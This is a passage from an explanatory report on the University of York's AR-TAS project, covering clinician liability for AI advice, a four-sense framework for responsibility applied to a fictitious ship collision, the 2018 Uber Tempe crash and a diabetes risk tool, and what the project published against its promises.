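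- Clinicians should not have to treat an AI tool as a senior colleague.
- Clinicians should use informed discretion about telling patients that they have used AI.
- Developers should design tools with the people who will use them.
- Tools should provide enough information without overloading the clinician.

The first recommendation is a temporary restriction until the second takes effect. In the meantime, the white paper advises hospitals to think carefully before buying a system that makes recommendations, unless product liability covers the harm or the supplier agrees to share the loss.

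The advice on disclosure is the most open to challenge. In the simulations, doctors did not mention the AI in 41 of 53 consultations with actors, and most of the actors did not mind. The 53 seem to include some consultations without AI, so the true rate of non-disclosure was probably below 77%. But Berz argues that patients are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment. The white paper goes some way towards this view by recommending that hospitals specify critical decisions for which doctors should always disclose the use of AI.

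In June 2026 the Medical Protection Society used the research in a campaign to change the law. Its *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) urges the government to class AI systems as products subject to strict liability, so that a patient would not have to prove fault. It adopts the term "liability sink" and credits the white paper to the society's foundation, York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy and the Improvement Academy in Bradford, but does not mention AR-TAS.

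Medical Protection wants the AI developer to share liability in two hypothetical cases. In one, a GP follows bad AI advice to increase a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, and the patient has a serious bleed. In the other, AI screening finds nothing abnormal on a chest X-ray, and a radiologist, reassured by this, misses a cancer. The second case exposes a weakness in the white paper's temporary restriction, because a tool that only provides information can still mislead a doctor.

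The campaign is good evidence that the York and Bradford work influenced policy debate, but it is not an independent endorsement. Medical Protection funded the research through its own foundation, and its members stand to gain if software companies bear more of the liability.

The Department of Health and Social Care said it would review the proposals, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, was already reviewing product liability, including how it applies to AI. Northern Ireland may get new rules sooner, because Medical Protection expects the EU's revised product liability directive, which expressly covers software, to apply there from 9 December 2026. Patients there could then have a claim against an AI developer that patients in the rest of the UK would lack.

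## What did AR-TAS promise to produce, and what did it publish?

The research on doctors and liability applied to medicine, but York had promised a method for any kind of autonomous system. It wanted designers, engineers, regulators, operators and users to be able to use the method to trace and allocate responsibility.

### The aims and the three levels

The University of York's *About the Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) project* defines tracing responsibility as starting from something a system decided or caused and working back, "as far as this is possible", to the human choices behind it, to explain how it came about. Allocating responsibility means assigning duties to people and organisations at each stage of a system's life, and deciding in advance who would be legally liable and morally responsible for different outcomes. For example, investigators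 trace responsibility after a self-driving car crashes, while a company allocates it before the car goes on sale by making decisions such as who must check the sensors.

York said the method would lead to "responsibility-by-design" and "responsibility-through-lifecycle", but did not formally define either term. Judging by the plan, responsibility-by-design means settling who is responsible for what while engineers are designing the system. Responsibility-through-lifecycle means updating those answers during use, maintenance and accident investigations, as duties pass from one party to another. York wanted engineers to know when their own duties passed to someone else.

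The University of York divided the work into three levels:

- At the conceptual level, philosophers and lawyers would clarify the kinds of responsibility, identify who can bear them, and work out where responsibility gaps appear and how to address them.
- At the assurance level, researchers would adapt methods that engineers already use for high-risk systems.
- At the practical level, the project would produce a step-by-step method for showing that the tracing and allocation of responsibility for a particular system was justified and complete.

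Habli told Riley that the practical level was for engineers who have no time for the theory and want to know exactly what to do.

AR-TAS's main output was to be the responsibility assurance case. A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, such as a test report. A responsibility assurance case would do the same for a claim about responsibility. It would identify who was responsible for which outcomes and in what way, explain how its authors worked this out, and argue that the answer was well justified and complete. Habli compared the two in the podcast. Nobody can prove that a system is safe or that an allocation of responsibility is right, so people have to judge the argument and evidence for either.

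York also promised to evaluate the method in real-world case studies, with help from clinicians, engineers, regulators and the public. In May 2023 Habli expected these to cover healthcare, driving or manufacturing.

Three papers that acknowledge the project's grant, EP/W011239/1, deal directly with this plan. One addresses the conceptual level and two the assurance level.

### Four senses of "responsible"

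The conceptual paper is *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, which the York team first posted in 2023 and then revised. In an earlier abstract, Porter and colleagues describe it as clarifying the concept of responsibility for people without a background in philosophy or law. The final version, published in the *Journal of Responsible Technology* in 2025, also gives readers a way to diagram responsibility and a general procedure for applying the ideas to a case.

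Porter and colleagues start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and examine each part separately. An actor can be an AI system, an individual human or an institution. An occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence, such as a collision. They mark the decisions, actions and omissions of AI systems with an asterisk to distinguish them from people's.

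The word "responsible" has four senses, which the paper takes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart:

| Sense | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A is a cause of O | A was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to bring O about |
| Role | A has a task, moral duty or legal duty concerning O | The duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict with A's other duties |
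| Legal liability | The law can punish A or make A pay compensation for O | For most crimes, a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind; for negligence, a duty of care, a breach of it, and resulting harm of a kind the duty covers |
| Moral | O is A's doing, or A deserves blame for it | See below |

Moral responsibility has two forms. An occurrence is morally *attributable* to an actor who caused it, could in practice have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The actor is also morally *accountable*, and so open to blame, if they fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe one another.

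Porter and colleagues assume that AI systems cannot be morally or legally responsible, so in their account an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but cannot have duties, be liable or deserve blame. They treat institutions as moral agents, assuming for simplicity that an institution's moral agency reduces to that of its members.

The senses build on one another. Causing a harm is necessary but not sufficient for liability and moral attributability. Porter and colleagues think this should reassure safety investigators who avoid the word "cause" because it sounds like blame, as NHS England has advised its own investigators to do.

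The rule is too strict for liability in general, however, because an employer can be vicariously liable without having caused the harm. Porter and colleagues mention vicarious liability but leave it out of their conditions, along with strict product liability, although both are central to the group's earlier legal work.

### The ship collision

Porter and colleagues apply the framework to a fictitious accident. A crewless cargo vessel is sailing between two ports, controlled by an operator on shore. The operator sees that it will hit a crewed vessel unless it changes course, but the connection fails before they can send a command. The crewless vessel detects the failure and switches to autonomous operation.

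Heavy rain and salt have badly degraded the images from the crewless vessel's inadequately maintained cameras. The collision-avoidance software combines these images with data from other sensors, including radar. Its developers trained it to cope when one source is poor, but this case is too extreme. The software fails to classify the other vessel in time, and the crewless vessel keeps its course. The other vessel's crew can see the crewless vessel's position and speed but not what it will do next. They expect it to follow the international collision rules, and they realise that it will not too late to avoid a collision that kills several of them.

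The lost connection, the missing command, the dirty cameras and the software's failure all bear *causal responsibility* for the collision, as does the manufacturer's earlier decision that the software was safe to install. Porter and colleagues draw these causes as a network without ranking them. The dirty cameras alone would not have caused the collision, because the operator could have steered the vessel away if the connection had held. They still count as a cause because they were a necessary part of the combination that caused it.

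*Role responsibility.* Porter and colleagues assume that six parties had legal duties to prevent failures in this chain: the communications provider, the operator, the vessel's owner, its manufacturer, the maker of the sensors and the developer of the software. The software had tasks but no legal duties. They ask when engineers have done enough to make such software safe, given that it will never classify every obstacle correctly, but leave the question open.

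To assess *legal liability*, a lawyer would ask whether each party breached its duty and whether the breach caused the deaths. This would include asking whether the owner had the cameras inspected and cleaned, and whether the sensor maker allowed for salt water. Tracing the software's error to a person or company could be extremely complicated, so the victims' families might prefer to sue over the cameras. The example assumes that a claim against the vessel's manufacturer succeeds. Prosecutors could also consider manslaughter charges for a gross breach of duty, or offences under British shipping law. One of these shipping offences requires no guilty state of mind, but the accused has a defence if they took all reasonable precautions.

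*Moral responsibility.* The operator's failure to send the command was one of the causes of the collision, but it is not morally attributable to the operator. They could not have sent the command with the connection down, so they did not meet the control condition. They might still deserve some of the blame for not raising an alarm, if they could have warned the other crew that way and had a moral duty to do so.

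The owner is in a weaker position, because it could have had the cameras maintained and could probably have foreseen the danger. The manufacturer could have chosen not to install the software, but it is harder to say whether it could have foreseen that the software's limits might lead to a fatal collision. Porter and colleagues expect moral responsibility in such cases to be spread across many parties.

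The example shows why it helps to separate occurrences as well as senses. Unlike the questions about the command and the alarm, "Was the operator responsible?" has no single answer. But Porter and colleagues wrote the legal duties and the successful claim into the story, so it does not test the framework or show that investigators using it would agree with one another or reach fairer conclusions.

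The dirty cameras also make the case easier, because the owner was careless in leaving them dirty. If the cameras had been clean and the software had failed for a reason nobody could have foreseen, perhaps no one would have met the knowledge condition. Porter and colleagues insist that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions unless it can "simply evaporate". Their own conditions allow for cases in which moral responsibility does evaporate, so the framework can't always close the responsibility gaps it locates.

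They acknowledge many of the simplifications. In their example, one manufacturer built the whole ship, and the analysis leaves out the fuel spill. The diagrams leave out regulators and legislators. The legal conditions come from common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, and cover only part of criminal and civil liability. The framework does not measure how much each party contributed and has no separate category for teams of humans and AI systems.

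### Turning the concepts into a safety analysis

In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) turned these ideas into an analysis that engineers could carry out, focusing on role responsibility. Their diagrams add resources, such as a training dataset or a warning signal, and show who uses them and who has authority over whom.

A team of specialists first lists the people, organisations and AI systems involved in operating the system, with their tasks and resources. It then adds those involved in developing it, and draws a diagram of the relationships between them. Next, the team goes through the diagram with a set of guidewords, which safety engineers use to think of ways a system might fail. A task might be missing, late, incorrect, duplicated, only partly done or assigned to the wrong person, or one person might have too many tasks. For each problem, the team considers the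 effect on safety and whether someone needs a new task.

Ryan and colleagues used this to trace responsibility for a real accident. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software kept reclassifying her and lost her earlier path each time, so it could not predict where she was going. The safety driver was distracted and intervened too late. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family out of court.

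The diagram of the planned roles shows the driver as one of several safeguards. The diagram of the accident shows how other safeguards failed. Uber analysed the risks inadequately and did not monitor the driver's attention properly, and the software's warning came late. These failures left the driver with more of the risk. Ryan and colleagues drew on published investigations that had already identified the main failures, so the example shows that the diagrams can organise such findings, but not that they would have revealed the problems before the accident.

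Their other example is about allocation. The York team was developing an AI tool that classifies a diabetic patient's risk of a complication or an event such as a heart attack in the next six months as high or low. The guidewords revealed several possible problems:

| Possible problem | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| Bugs in the software used to build the tool | The developer assesses the software |
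| Gaps in the training data | The developer checks the data and compensates where possible |
| A misleading prediction | The team follows up patients to check the tool's performance, and gives priority to the clinician's expertise |
| An explanation that adds little | The clinician discusses the case with the patient and relies on their own expertise |
| Wrong treatment because of a false prediction | The clinician does the same, and also consults the tool's explanation |

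Many of the responses depend on the clinician. Ryan and colleagues recognise that this could lengthen consultations and increase the clinician's burden of risk, which is the "liability sink" problem again. The result is useful because the researchers found the problem in their own design before anyone was harmed. But they had no independent measure of whether the analysis was complete and relied mainly on expert review. They planned to build a safety case framework around the diagrams.

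### Responsibility as evidence in a safety case

A 2025 white paper by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, goes further, proposing that engineers include the diagrams as evidence in a system's safety case. Project managers already use charts of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed, but Ryan and colleagues consider these too crude for AI supply chains or questions of legal liability. Engineers would instead draw an initial diagram of planned duties, then one or more analysed diagrams showing what happens if people or components fail.

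The white paper also changes the account of moral responsibility, using "answerability" instead of "attributability" and "accountability". Discussions with safety practitioners had helped persuade the team that those two terms could sound too condemnatory for a profession that wants people to report mistakes without fear. People are answerable for something if it is reasonable to ask them to justify it, and whether they deserve blame depends on the reasons they give.

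In 2024, Ryan and colleagues gave Uber only causal responsibility for its poor risk analysis in the Tempe example, because staff were under so much pressure that the analysis was possibly not voluntary. That was generous to the company, since much of the pressure seems to have come from within it. In the white paper, by contrast, Uber is answerable, and the pressure is part of the explanation that individual employees might give.

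The new version of the diabetes example is about bias. The training database had about 20 times as many records from less deprived patients as from more deprived ones. About 15% of the data was missing for the more deprived group, compared with about 5% for the less deprived group. The tool could be less accurate for more deprived patients as a result. No single clinician caused this. Clinics had kept the records for ordinary care, so nobody had been responsible for collecting data to train an AI system.

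Ryan and colleagues give the AI developer the new task of compensating for the bias, partly by estimating the missing values. A developer who only partly does this is answerable for the shortfall, but may be able to justify it by showing that they reduced the risk as far as possible and disclosed the remaining risk. Clinicians could still be liable for a wrong decision, but they would know to question the tool's predictions for deprived patients.

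This is a practical way to record responsibility, but it is more modest than the planned responsibility assurance case. The diagrams support a safety argument but do not form a separate argument that the allocation of responsibility is complete. Ryan and colleagues say it is not feasible to document every decision that could affect safety, so completeness is hard to claim. The result is closer to the suggestion in *Mind the Gaps* that a safety case should show how responsibility is divided.

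The white paper reports positive initial feedback from experts but says that a formal study with industry safety engineers, or a trial on a real safety case, would still be valuable.

### The practical level

AR-TAS appears not to have published a complete responsibility assurance case. On the project's home page, the University of York says only that the project will produce one. There also appears to be no published case study in which Wayve, HORIBA MIRA, Ufonia or an NHS organisation applied the project's method to one of its own systems. Unpublished trials may exist, since companies often keep safety documents confidential.

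The diabetes tool is the closest match to the promised healthcare study. It was a real system under development, and Lawton, of the Bradford hospital trust, advised on the work. But the York researchers analysed their own tool and did not report a trial in which clinicians or regulators used the method. Shared CAIRE involved NHS doctors, but it tested different kinds of AI advice. The published driving example is the Uber crash, which the researchers studied from public documents. No manufacturing example has turned up.

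Members of the team also worked on a related kind of assurance case, about ethics in general. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a reusable template for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably object to its use. The argument covers benefits, harms and human autonomy, and then whether these are fairly distributed. The paper illustrates the template with a hypothetical robo-taxi service and leaves applying it to real systems for later work.

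*Ethics in conversation*, by Kaas, Porter and colleagues, discusses autonomous AI voice agents in healthcare. Ufonia makes such a product, so the paper may be connected with that partnership. Neither ethics paper has a confirmed link to the AR-TAS grant. An argument that a system is ethically acceptable also does not establish who is responsible if it causes harm.
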